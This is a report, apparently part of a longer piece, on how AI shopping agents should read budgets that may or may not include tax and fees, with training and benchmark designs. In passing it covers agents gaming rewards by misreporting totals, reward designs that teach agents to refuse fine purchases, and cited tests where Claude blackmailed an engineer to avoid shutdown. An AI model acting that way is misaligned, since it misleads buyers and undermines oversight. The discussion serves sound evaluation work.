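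This safeguard works only if people read the screen. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) studied 16 people who used AI agents. Three said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 they had approved a request that didn't make its effects clear.

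These studies concern permissions for software and files. People may pay more attention to a request to spend $444.60 than to one to run a command, but someone who approves several grocery orders a week could develop the same habit. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) warns that commercial agents' reliance on frequent approvals creates a high risk of fatigue, which can lead people to ignore warnings or grant too much access.

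Repeated approval is also poor evidence of what a buyer wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that it may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A shopping agent shouldn't treat ten quick approvals as proof that its user budgets before tax, because she may have approved them without reading. The study suggests stronger warnings or extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. By that standard, a nonrefundable room that might exceed the limit needs a more prominent prompt than a returnable lamp that fits however the budget is read.

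The numbers on the screen should come from the seller's checkout, not the agent's summary. Li, Cao and colleagues found that simulated users believed 56 percent of failed action tasks were complete when they saw only the agent's final reply and open pages. The figure fell to 27 percent after they saw what had changed on the website. Misleading replies were only one reason, since some agents had correctly stopped where the user asked them to.

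An agent can ask about the budget in the same message that asks the buyer to confirm the booking. It could show the Grand at "$444.60, which is $44.60 over $400 with tax" beside the Station Hotel at $392, and let her choose. This interrupts her once instead of twice, and she doesn't have to reject an offer and wait for another. Rejecting an offer may also be more annoying than answering a question. Zhang, Chao and colleagues assume so in their test, where a rejected proposal uses up more of the simulated user's patience than a question does.

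Her choice would settle this purchase but, like the approved $410 cart, it wouldn't show what her limit covers. To save a rule for next time, the agent still has to ask for one.

### Purchases while the user is away

An agent with permission to buy on its own may find a pivotal offer while its user is asleep or on a plane. If the offer will last until she can reply, the agent can send a question and wait. If the offer will expire soon, the question is worth less because her answer may come too late. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that she replies in time, and the agent will skip the room if she doesn't. The question then saves $3 on average instead of $6, which is unlikely to justify waking her.

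A free hold or a booking with free cancellation can give the shopper time to answer the agent's question. The agent should first check whether the seller charges the card immediately, since an immediate charge could overdraw her account even if she cancels the next day.

The best time to ask about tax is when the shopper lets the agent buy without approval. She is already thinking about her spending limit, and one answer can cover every purchase the agent makes while she is away. Her answer could also go into the payment mandate, if the protocol has a place for it.

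If she never answered and can't be reached, the strict reading is the safer choice for most purchases, but it doesn't always have the smaller expected loss. If the agent has found the last two seats for a concert and missing them would be as bad as losing $150, the expected loss is $45 under the strict reading and $31.50 under the loose one, so by the formula the agent should buy the seats. A developer might reasonably forbid that anyway, because the $150 is the agent's own estimate of what the concert is worth to her, and the agent's operator may earn a commission on the sale.

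## How a default could be built into an agent

A developer could build a default into an agent by writing it into the agent's instructions, storing it in a structured record of each budget, enforcing it with a calculator that controls payment, or training the model to apply it. The examples below assume that a limit covers the final price unless the user says otherwise, but the same methods would work for a limit on the price before tax.

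### Written instructions and published guidelines

The cheapest method is a paragraph that the model reads before every request. For a shopping agent, it could be:

> Treat a spending limit as a cap on the final price of the whole order, including tax, mandatory fees and delivery, unless the user says otherwise. If an offer fits only when you leave out one of these charges, state the final price and ask before buying. If you can't find the final price, tell the user which charge is missing.

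A default instruction gives every user the same starting point, and the provider can publish it so that people know what to expect. But the model may not follow it correctly. Dozens of steps into a search, it may compare the limit with the largest number on the page, or try to apply the instruction but add up the bill wrongly.

The words "unless the user says otherwise" matter because, in OpenAI's system, users direct a model's work within constraints that developers set (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). If a developer wrote only "always count tax against the budget", the agent might count it even for a user who asked for a room at "$400 before tax".

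The company that makes the model can also publish guidelines that apply to every product built on it. OpenAI revised its guidelines, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI writes that models need good judgment in situations their instructions "don't explicitly address". It treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. On that view, "under $400" is strong evidence of what the buyer wants, but the agent shouldn't treat it as permission to buy an item just because $399 appears on the page.

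The Spec also limits how far a model may go beyond the user's words. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage under which a model shouldn't treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision "the user has already made". If an agent predicts that a buyer would pay $444.60 for a room near a family wedding, it can suggest the room but can't treat the prediction as her approval.

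Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or an action is expensive, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals. In the Spec's example, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user first if the payee's bank details have changed. Booking a nonrefundable room that exceeds the user's limit only after tax is similar, because one detail makes a routine payment risky.

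KIberblick also reports that preferences a model infers from context can never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. With the sample instruction above, an agent therefore couldn't leave tax out of the budget just because the user seemed to ignore tax in past purchases. It could if she had said "before tax", because the instruction allows for that.

None of these principles determines whether a $400 budget includes tax, so a guideline would have to be more specific. It would also need a difficult example. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers too obvious to show a model what to do in hard cases. An example of an agent spending $4,000 against a $400 limit would have the same flaw. The hotel that costs $390 before tax and $444.60 after would be a more useful example.

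The Spec distinguishes user-level principles, which a user can override explicitly, from guidelines, which are weaker defaults that context alone can override. A budget rule could make counting mandatory fees a user-level principle, since the evidence for it is strong, and counting tax a guideline. A pasted link to a pre-tax listing might then be enough reason for the agent to leave out tax, but not to leave out a resort fee.

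OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect its Model Spec, so a published guideline is better evidence of what a company wants than of what its agent will do.

### A structured budget record

Instead of relying on the model to remember a sentence, the developer can have it fill in a form when the request arrives. For "a hotel in Chicago, two nights, under $400", the record might be:

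| Field | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 400 US dollars | User's words |
| Form | Cap | User's words ("under") |
| Scope | Room, mandatory fees and tax | Default |
| Unit | Whole stay | Agent's inference |
| Period | One purchase | Agent's inference |
| Firmness | Ask before exceeding | Default |

The record keeps the budget in one place throughout a long search, and other software can read it. The user can also check it. If she meant $400 a night, she can correct the unit without repeating the whole request.

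The last column is meant to keep the agent from treating a guess as a fact. According to KIberblick, the Model Spec says that models should distinguish what a user said from what the model inferred, and should not save a one-time request as a lasting preference unless the user says so. A "before tax" limit for a work trip therefore belongs only in that trip's record.

The form is useful only if the model reads the request correctly. If the model wrongly enters "room only" under scope, every later step will apply the wrong limit, and the neat record may make the mistake harder to question. Requiring an answer in every field also encourages the model to invent one, so it is better to let the model enter "not stated" and have the software fill in the default.

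Some budgets don't fit the fields. In "Under $400, but I'd stretch for a lake view," how firm the limit is depends on the room. The developer could add a field for the buyer's exact words, so that the agent can reread them when it finds a room with a lake view for $415.

### A calculator that controls payment

Ordinary software can check the arithmetic. The developer puts a small program between the agent and the payment system, and the program releases the money only if the total is within the limit. It reads the itemized bill from the seller's checkout, selects the charges listed in the record's scope, adds them up and compares the sum with the limit. For the hotel, it would add $340, $50 and $54.60, get $444.60 and refuse to pay. If the buyer then said her limit was before tax, it would add only the first two charges, get $390 and allow the purchase.

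*ShoppingBench* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulated store where agents can write and run short programs to check a basket against a voucher and a budget. In one illustration, the program returns a price of 112, a discount of 10 and a final price of 102. That basket would fit a budget of 103, the figure in one of the sample requests, only after the voucher is applied.

The labels in that example could also cause a calculator to go wrong. The program uses "total_price" for the 112 before the discount. The researchers' scoring formula also has a "total_price", which must be no more than the budget, but there the name presumably refers to the amount after the voucher. A developer who matched the two by name would reject a basket the shopper could afford.

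In ShoppingBench, the agent decides whether to run the calculation. A program that controls payment would run it every time, even when the agent was confident or a misleading page had led it to conclude that the order was within budget. If a charge is missing, the program should return "unknown" and hold the payment. It should also keep a running total for the whole errand, so that an agent can't get a $600 basket past a $400 limit by splitting it into two orders.

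A card limit alone can enforce a budget for the final price, but not a budget for the price before tax. A $400 budget before tax allows a total of up to $456 at a hotel with 14 percent tax. If the developer capped the card at $456, the agent could also spend $456 on a room in a place with no hotel tax, which would be $56 over the buyer's budget. The calculator needs the itemized bill to separate the room price from the tax.

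The calculator can't check whether the record contains the limit the buyer meant, even if its sums are correct. It will also block purchases she would have wanted, so she needs a way to approve the $444.60 room. The software should record her approval as an exception for that order instead of switching off the check.

### Training the model

If a good calculator checks its purchases, an untrained agent might never overspend but still shop poorly. It could keep filling baskets that the calculator rejects, or ask needlessly about tax on a $90 room. Training could teach it to notice pivotal offers early and respond sensibly.

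No published work found so far trains an agent to recognize which charges a budget covers, so the procedure below is a proposal that combines methods from related work. Related research is growing, and the coupon benchmark by Li and colleagues cites two 2026 papers on training shopping agents, *Shopping Companion* and *ShopSimulator*.

#### From a legal definition to examples

The developer starts by turning each of a rule's definitions into a scenario. The US federal rule separates mandatory charges from optional ones, so one scenario could have a $380 room with a $30 breakfast the guest must buy, and another could have the same room with a $30 breakfast the guest can decline. If the limit is $400 and there are no other charges, the agent should reject the room in the first scenario, where the total is $410, and remove the breakfast and book the room in the second. Pairs like this keep the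 model from learning a shortcut such as treating any room with breakfast as too expensive.

Next, the developer varies the place, the product and the wording. Six types of charge, five places, eight products and ten ways of stating a limit give 2,400 combinations, though some, such as a hotel room with a delivery fee, make no sense. The wordings should include "$400 all in" and "$400 before tax" as well as "under $400", so that the model learns to drop the default when the user states what the limit covers.

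Li and colleagues write each test request around a hidden basket that they have already checked, so every task has a solution. Training would also need tasks with no acceptable offer, because otherwise the agent could learn that declining is always a mistake.

Each scenario then needs a label for the right act:

| Request | Best available offer | Right act |
|---|---|---|
| "$400 all in" | $392 with all charges | Buy |
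| "$400 all in" | $444.60 with all charges | Decline |
| "Under $400", with permission to buy | $390 before tax, $444.60 after, nonrefundable | Ask |
| "Show me some hotels under $400" | $390 before tax, $444.60 after | Disclose: list it with the full price and say that tax puts it over $400 |

The developer's chosen default enters the model through the labels. The right label is easy to determine for the first two requests, but for the third it depends on how likely the buyer is to count tax in her budget and how much a mistake would hurt her. If the developer's simulated buyers count tax 70 percent of the time and real buyers only 30 percent, the agent will learn the wrong default and still do well in training.

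#### Fine-tuning and then reinforcement

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce good examples. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 attempt 2,410 shopping tasks and kept only the attempts that fully succeeded, about half of the total. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, on 5,552 individual steps from those attempts.

Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks itself, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. For a budget default, the score should come from the simulated store's checkout total, because an agent scored on its own summary could raise its score by describing a purchase as within budget even when it wasn't.

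A simple reward for one task is

R = S − *a*O − *d*D − *q*Q

S is 1 if the agent buys something suitable within the simulated buyer's intended limit, or correctly declines when nothing qualifies, and 0 otherwise. O is 1 if the purchase exceeds that limit. D is 1 if the agent declines after finding an acceptable offer. Q is 1 if it asks a question whose answer couldn't have changed what it should do. The weights *a*, *d* and *q* set the penalty for each mistake.

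Suppose an offer has a 95 percent chance of fitting however the agent reads the budget, and a 5 percent chance of exceeding what the buyer meant. A question would reveal which. The average rewards are:

| Weights | Buy | Decline | Ask, then act | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 5, *d* = 1, *q* = 0.4 | 0.70 | −0.90 | 0.62 | Buy |
| *a* = 5, *d* = 1, *q* = 0 | 0.70 | −0.90 | 1.00 | Ask |
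| *a* = 50, *d* = 1, *q* = 0.4, buyer unavailable | −1.55 | −0.90 | Not possible | Decline |

If needless questions carry no penalty, asking always scores at least as well as acting, so the agent learns to ask every time. If the penalty for overspending is very large, an agent shopping overnight learns to refuse an offer that is almost certainly fine, and it will never buy anything if it has at least that much doubt about every offer. In this example, refusing the offer becomes the better choice once *a* passes 37.

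The weights in the top row also work for the hotel at $390 before tax. If there is a 70 percent chance that the buyer counts tax, booking has an average reward of −3.20 and declining has one of 0.40. Asking earns the full 1.00, with no penalty, because the buyer's answer could change what the agent should do. With these weights, the agent would buy the almost certain offer and ask about the hotel.

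This reward treats a $2 overspend like a $200 one. The developer could make the penalty grow with the amount, but an agent might then learn to go slightly over whenever the product was good enough. S also has to include suitability, or the agent could collect rewards by booking the cheapest bed in the wrong part of town. Suitability is harder to calculate than a price. The benchmark by Li and colleagues combines fixed checks with language model graders, which agreed with expert-reviewed human judgments about 97 percent of the time.

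#### Results from ShoppingBench

Wang and colleagues followed the same two stages, and one of their four task types gives the shopper a budget and a voucher. The untrained small model succeeded on 8.4 percent of these tasks. Fine-tuning on examples from GPT-4.1's attempts raised that to 30.4 percent, the same as GPT-4.1's own rate. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 33.2 percent, a gain of only seven successes in 250 tasks, which could be due to chance.

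Reinforcement learning helped more with finding one shop that sold several products, raising the success rate from 39.2 to 53.2 percent. On tasks that required outside knowledge, the success rate fell from 52.7 to 46.7 percent. A developer who trains an agent on budgets should therefore check whether it has become worse at other tasks.

To succeed at a budget task, an agent had to choose the right products and keep the total within budget. The average match between the chosen products and the right ones rose from 45.5 to 79.0 percent over the two stages, so much of the improvement may have come from better searching. When the researchers examined 60 of GPT-4.1's failed attempts across the benchmark, missing or mismatched product attributes were the most common cause.

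The study's reward scored whether the model's output had the correct format and whether its tool calls matched the expected ones, but not whether the basket stayed within budget. The study is good evidence that a small model can learn this kind of shopping from examples, but it doesn't test a reward based on the checkout total. Its voucher tasks also spell out the discount rules, so the agent doesn't have to decide whether the budget includes tax.

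#### Whether the training would carry over

A trained agent will encounter charges missing from its training examples, such as import duty or a foreign card fee. The closest evidence on whether it would handle them correctly comes from Anthropic's research on a much more serious problem, which was how to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

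In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained the model on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test. The assistant behaved well in all of them, but the training reduced the rate of misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the assistant's reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

They then tried conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Training on these improved behavior as much as the test-like examples had, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did better on a broader behavioral audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow Anthropic's published principles more closely, the rate of misbehavior was 19 percent.

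If the same holds for budgets, an example should explain that the resort fee counts because the guest can't stay without paying it, not only show the agent declining the room. Some examples could also ask for advice, such as whether a man who asked his friend to book something "under $400" should repay the full $444.60. Nobody appears to have tested whether the findings on ethical dilemmas extend to shopping in this way.

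Kutasov and colleagues think direct training makes sense for some narrow problems, such as a particular trick for getting around a model's safeguards. Counting hotel tax toward a budget may be narrow enough to train directly. Explanations would probably matter more for unfamiliar charges, where the model has no example to copy.

What a model reads before fine-tuning can also affect what it learns from the fine-tuning examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a set of guidelines, then fine-tuned them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which guidelines their documents had discussed. A shopping agent that learns to decline the $444.60 room might conclude that it should protect the buyer's money, or that it should follow the pricing law for hotels. Both lessons fit the example,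 but they would lead to different results for the contact lenses with a $30 processing fee, which the federal rule doesn't cover.

Lindsey (2026) wrote in Anthropic's December *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. A developer therefore has good reason to keep the calculator even after the model does well in training.

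### Keeping the rules current

Pricing rules change more often than most developers would want to retrain a model. Three of the rules described earlier took effect in 2025, and the US airfare rules may change next.

An agent that compares the final price with the buyer's limit still needs to know these rules, because they help it interpret the seller's listed price. Under current US law, a hotel's listed price of $390 may leave out tax. If a later rule required hotels to include tax, the Chicago stay would be listed at $444.60. An agent that had memorized the old rule might add the 14 percent tax again, get $506.84, and reject the room for a buyer with a $450 limit.

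A developer who wanted a model to memorize the rules could train it on documents about them. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents taught facts about Claude's principles better than conversations containing the same information. But the developer would have to repeat the training each time the rules changed, and the model would probably have read many web pages describing the old law.

A dated table seems better. Each row would give the place, the type of product, the charge, whether sellers may leave it out of the displayed price, the dates the rule applies, the legal source and the date it was last checked. For the Chicago hotel, the row would show that sellers may omit government charges starting May 12, 2025, under section 464.1 of the federal rule. When the law changed, a person could close that row and add another. If a row was overdue for checking, the agent would treat the displayed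 price as incomplete and go to the checkout for the total.

The developer could train the model to use the table by including a different version with each scenario, sometimes with invented rules, and rewarding the model for following that version. A model that relied on its memory of the law would then earn less reward. The developer could also generate the training labels from the table, so that changing one row would update every example that depended on it.

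A new law shouldn't change the budgets users have already set. If a buyer's standing record gave its scope as "the total price under US law", a rule that added tax to hotel prices would reduce the most she could pay for a stay from $456 to $400. The record should list the charges themselves, such as "room and mandatory fees, before tax".

An error in a shared table can affect every user, so someone with legal training should review each change. If the agent logs which version of the table it used for each purchase, the provider can identify the buyers affected by an error and offer them refunds.

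## How to test whether an agent keeps to a budget as meant

A developer who builds a default into an agent still has to test whether the agent follows it. An agent can break a budget because it misunderstood what the limit covers, or it can understand the limit but search badly or add up the bill wrongly. Published benchmarks mostly test searching and adding up.

### ComboShoppingBench

ComboShoppingBench, the coupon benchmark by Li, Mao and colleagues, checks budgets in more detail than the other tests described here. Of its 291 requests, 151 are for ordinary goods, 90 are for takeout or fast local delivery, and 50 combine the two. Typical requests are for a phone with compatible accessories or a meal for four. The agent searches a fixed catalog of about 4.3 million products and 5,171 local stores, and gets five or six coupons, some of which can't be used together.

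To pass a task, the agent must choose a suitable basket, follow the rules on coupons and budget, explain the purchase clearly, and report the prices correctly. A program recalculates the final payment for whatever basket the agent proposes, so more than one basket can pass.

The researchers tested 11 models with and without extended reasoning, or "thinking". These are some of the results:

| Model | Kept to the budget | Reported prices correctly | Passed everything |
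|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, thinking | 86.3% | 90.4% | 61.2% |
| GLM-5.2, thinking | 83.5% | 90.4% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, thinking | 87.3% | 88.0% | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 80.1% | 94.5% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.5, no thinking | 61.9% | 70.8% | 14.4% |

GPT-5.5 with thinking had the best overall score. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept to the budget slightly more often, by about three tasks. Newer models have come out since, including the GPT-6 Astra model in the studies of clarifying questions, so these scores probably understate what agents can do in December 2026.

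The remaining 13.7 percent for GPT-5.5 may include underspending as well as overspending, because an agent could also fail the 191 tasks with a target or a range by spending too little.

Thinking improved scores for most models, but not all. With thinking on, Qwen3.6-27B kept to the budget in 63.2 percent of tasks, down from 74.6 percent without it. It also used its calculator less, an average of 1.19 times per task instead of 4.21, and made more calculation errors. This is another reason to put a calculator in control of payment.

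The benchmark barely tests how an agent interprets a budget, because its rules already define every budget as a limit on the amount paid after coupons and delivery. The calculation leaves out tax, and only local stores charge for delivery, so nothing can be added to the bill for ordinary goods. An agent could therefore pass every task and still misread "under $400" for a hotel.

Approximate targets are a partial exception. The templates for caps and ranges specify "the final payable", but the one for targets has only "The budget is around N CNY", where N is an amount in yuan. An agent could read that as the price of a meal before the delivery fee and fail for that reason. The published scores don't separate such failures from mistakes in arithmetic. The accepted range around each target comes from the 35-person questionnaire described earlier, which covered only final payments.

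### What other shopping tests count

Li, Mao and colleagues compare their benchmark with seven others. They report that WebShop, DeepShop, ShoppingComp and WebMall don't check the budget against the final payment, and that ShoppingBench, Shopping Companion and EComAgentBench check it only partly. They chose the categories and gave their own benchmark full marks in each, so the comparison is more useful for finding differences between the benchmarks than for ranking them.

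In ShoppingBench, Wang and colleagues treat free shipping as a feature that a listing either has or lacks, like a color. A shopper can ask for it, but delivery charges don't count toward the budget.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues used a simpler mock shop called ACES, with eight products on one page and no checkout. In one task, only one product fit the stated budget. They ran this task 50 times for each category tested, shuffling the products' positions. The newest models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, made almost no mistakes. These models could therefore compare one visible price with one limit, which is much easier than choosing which of the several prices on a hotel bill to compare.

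*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic test that uses nine simulated marketplaces, including ones for lodging and food delivery. The price shown for each version of a product is the price charged at checkout, so the agent never has to deal with a tax added later.

| Test | Amount checked | Delivery | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Mao and colleagues | Final payment after coupons | Counted for local stores, absent for ordinary goods | Absent |
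| Wang and colleagues | Basket total, allowing for a voucher | A feature of the listing, with no charge | Absent |
| Allouah and colleagues | Price on the page | Absent | Absent |
| Li, Epperson and colleagues | Price of the version the buyer needs | Nothing added to the displayed price | Nothing added to the displayed price |

An agent that always forgot hotel tax could get a perfect score on any of these tests.

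### Late prices and altered totals

Other experiments test how agents cope when a website makes the price hard to see. In CAVEAT, Li, Epperson and colleagues gave agents the same request and the same products in two shops. The control shop presented the products neutrally, while the other used common sales methods such as sponsored listings, preselected extras and drip pricing. The researchers could also turn on one method at a time.

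GPT-5.6 Sol, set to use little reasoning, bought the best product in all 60 runs in the control shop. It did so in 50 runs when the shop used only drip pricing, which showed the price of a basic version in the search results and the price of the version the buyer needed only on the product page. A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra, bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 runs, each time the drip-priced one. Preselected extras had less effect on Sol, which still made the best purchase in 54 runs.

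Confusion about prices also led agents to reject good offers. The researchers identified 23 failed runs in which an agent found the best product but ruled it out because it misread, forgot or misjudged a fact. Most often, the agent confused the list price with the price the buyer would pay. A test that counted only overspending would miss these mistakes.

The researchers then had the agent write down the buyer's requirements before it started browsing and gave it a tool for checking its evidence before buying. With all the sales methods turned on, these changes raised Terra's rate of best purchases from 11.7 to 66.7 percent. Putting similar advice in the prompt instead raised it only to 30 percent.

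In a harder shop with 2,112 products per task, Sol never made the best purchase without help. It did so 6.7 percent of the time with the written requirements alone, 66.7 percent with the checking tool alone, and 80 percent with both. These results suggest that a budget record needs a check to go with it. They don't show that a record alone is nearly useless, because this version had only five tasks and much of the difficulty was in searching.

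Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, raised the total on the checkout page above the sum of the listed charges, for example to 120 percent of the correct amount. GPT-5.1 consistently missed the discrepancy and went ahead with the purchase, even when instructed to check that the total equaled the items plus shipping and tax, minus discounts, and to stop if it didn't.

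GPT-5.1 also had the highest completion rate on these tasks, at 59 percent when it had only a general warning about untrustworthy websites. An order with an inflated total still counted as complete, so an agent could raise its completion rate by overpaying. The researchers therefore report unsafe purchases separately. A developer who compared agents only by completion rate could choose the one that was worst at noticing a wrong total.

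### Fees and extras that agents overlook

Two papers from 2025 tested agents on dark patterns, which are page designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) group fees revealed late, automatically added items and preselected extras as "sneaking". On their generated websites, these tricks worked in 62.5 percent of attempts on an agent running GPT-5, 86.2 percent with Claude Sonnet 4 and 50 percent with o3. They worked on people 54.5 percent of the time.

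People resisted the other categories much better than the agents did, but they fell for sneaking about as often as the best agent did. A buyer's approval of a cart is therefore weak evidence that it contains nothing unwanted. The figures combine several tricks, and the researchers made all of them avoidable, so the figures don't show how an agent treats a resort fee that every guest must pay.

*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2025) included a shop that added a warranty to the cart without asking. This kind of trick, called sneaking, worked 33.9 percent of the time across six agents. It worked 74.1 percent of the time on one agent, Skyvern, and never on another, VisualWebArena.

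VisualWebArena wasn't necessarily more careful. It completed only 30.8 percent of its tasks on sites without tricks, compared with 72 percent for Skyvern. When the researchers watched recordings of the weaker agents, they found that some had given up before reaching the trick. Shi and colleagues calculate their rate of unsafe actions only from runs that reached the altered page. A budget test should do the same, because an agent that never reaches the checkout can't overspend there.

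### Paying more without breaking the limit

Sellers can also get an agent to pay more without pushing it over budget. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave language models pairs of closely matched products and added a sentence such as "Only a few left in stock" to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase measures how much more the model will pay because of the added sentence.

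Six of the tested sentences and framings looked about equally strong when prices were the same, because models chose the promoted product at least 95 percent of the time. But the premiums ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent. On $150 headphones, that means paying an extra $2.40 to $32.10, all within a $200 limit.

Agents can miss a cheaper product even without a sales message. Allouah and colleagues report that when one of several otherwise identical products in the ACES shop was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9 percent of the time. They hadn't told the model to look for the lowest price, so it didn't disobey instructions. A developer could catch such losses by recording the price of the cheapest equally suitable offer next to the price the agent paid.

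### A test with 36 cells

No published test seems to check what an agent does when the buyer hasn't said which charges count toward the budget. The design proposed below combines four offers, three wordings and three places, for a total of 36 cells.

Each offer has a base price of 370 in the local currency. Three of the offers have one added charge of 50, which brings the final price to 420:

- a hotel room with a resort fee
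- a hotel room with tax
- a desk chair with delivery, which the buyer can't collect in person

The fourth offer is a hotel room with nothing added. Each checkout states that no other charges apply. The added charges are all the same size, so size can't explain any difference in how the agent treats them. The delivery offer uses a chair because a hotel room can't be delivered. The developer should also run a few trials of the chair with tax instead of delivery, to see whether the product makes a difference.

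The buyer gives the agent permission to buy and writes "under 400", "400 all in" or "400 before tax". The test is set in California, the UK and Australia because their laws treat tax and delivery differently. California lets sellers leave both out of the advertised price, the UK requires sellers to include both, and Australia requires them to include tax but lets them state delivery separately. The simulated store displays each offer as the local law allows, so the room that carries tax is first shown at 370 in California, without the tax, and at 420 in the UK, with it.

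If the agent reads "under 400" as a limit on the local legal total, it should reach these results:

| Added charge | California | UK | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resort fee | Over | Over | Over |
| Tax | Within | Over | Over |
| Delivery | Within | Over | Within |
| None | Within | Within | Within |

An agent that uses the final price as its default would find the offer over the limit in all nine cells with an added charge. The two defaults therefore give different results in three of these 12 cells. When the request says "before tax", they differ in two more cells, delivery in California and delivery in Australia. When it says "all in", they never differ, so a test with only "all in" requests couldn't tell the two agents apart.

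The offers with nothing added catch a different mistake. An agent that has learned to add 20 percent VAT to every British price would turn 370 into 444 and reject a room the buyer could afford.

On real sites, the agent may not be able to find the total. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out that a page can comply with the US fees rule and still not give an agent enough information to check a budget. A developer could add test offers whose tax never appears before payment. The agent should hold payment on those offers, however the buyer words the limit.

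### What to score

| Score | What the developer counts | Who would do badly |
|---|---|---|
| Overspending | Purchases above the intended limit, and by how much | An agent that trusts the first price |
| Wrongful declining | Refusals of offers within the limit | An agent that never buys |
| Needless questions | Questions whose answer couldn't change the right act | An agent that asks about every order |
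| Reported total | Messages whose total matches the checkout | An agent that buys at 420 and reports 370 |

The developer should report the four scores separately, because an agent can get a perfect score on one by failing another. An agent that declines every purchase never overspends, and one that always asks can avoid both overspending and wrongly declining purchases.

The agent doesn't need to ask about the budget in at least 21 of the 36 cells: the 12 with "all in", the six others with nothing added, and the three where the buyer wrote "before tax" and only tax takes the price over 400. In the remaining cells, a question could be worthwhile. The simulated buyer should answer it from a fixed script, such as "Yes, count delivery", because a language model playing the buyer might invent a new requirement.

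These scores resemble the terms of the training reward described earlier, so the developer has to keep the test scenarios out of the training data. Otherwise the agent could score well on the test by memorizing them.

#### How many trials it takes

Suppose an agent overspends in 10 of 100 trials. The true rate could easily be lower or higher than 10 percent. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

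(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed failure rate, 0.10, *n* is the number of trials, 100, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The interval is about 5.5 to 17.4 percent. A second agent with 15 failures in 100 trials might be no worse than the first. An agent with no failures in 100 trials could still have a true failure rate as high as 3.7 percent, which is high for software that buys things every day.

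With 40 failures in 400 trials, the interval narrows to about 7.4 to 13.3 percent. Quadrupling the trials halves the width. A hundred trials in every cell already means 3,600 runs, so a developer with little money for testing might run most of the trials in the cells where a mistake would cost buyers the most.

The formula assumes the trials are independent. Running the same five hotels 20 times each gives 100 results, but they are weaker evidence about other hotels than results from 100 different hotels would be. Li, Epperson and colleagues allow for this by keeping all runs of a task together when they calculate their intervals.

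### Where the right answers come from

The developer can't score overspending without knowing what the buyer's limit covers. In the test cases where the buyer says "all in", the wording makes this clear. For "under 400", the developer could use surveys of buyers, legal texts, or records of refunds and complaints to decide what the limit covers.

#### Surveys

A survey is the most direct source. Researchers should ask whether an itemized bill keeps to the limit, and also how annoyed the buyer would be, because a person can agree that 420 is over the limit but not mind paying it. The first answer helps determine what the words mean, and the second helps set the penalty for a mistake.

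A survey that produces one answer per cell loses the differences between people. If 60 percent of Californians leave tax out of "under 400", scoring every purchase by the majority answer would ignore the other 40 percent. A better test would have each participant write a request for something they actually want, then mark which of several bills they would accept. The developer could run the agent on each request and score it by that participant's answers. Participants should write their requests before they see the bills, since a line for tax might make them think about tax for the first time.

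#### Legal texts

Legal texts can supply an answer for nearly every cell with little effort, and two lawyers would probably agree on most of the answers. But these texts define what a seller must display. If a developer takes the labels from them, an agent that follows the legal default will automatically get a perfect score, even if buyers meant something else.

#### Refunds and complaints

Refunds and complaints come from real purchases. But buyers rarely complain about an offer they never saw, so complaint records would contain many overspends and hardly any offers the agent wrongly refused. Refunds ordered by a regulator can cover too many cases, because they can go to everyone who paid a fee, as they did at the driving schools.

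#### When the sources disagree

The three sources could easily disagree about the Californian room with tax. By the legal total, the room is within the limit. Survey respondents might split 60 to 40 on whether it is, and complaints would come almost entirely from buyers who thought tax counted. Because averaging these into one label would hide the disagreement, the developer could publish the agent's score under each set of labels. If an agent overspends in 5 percent of trials under the legal labels and 40 percent under the buyers' own labels, the developer would know that the problem comes from the default rather than from the agent's arithmetic.

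### How a good score can mislead

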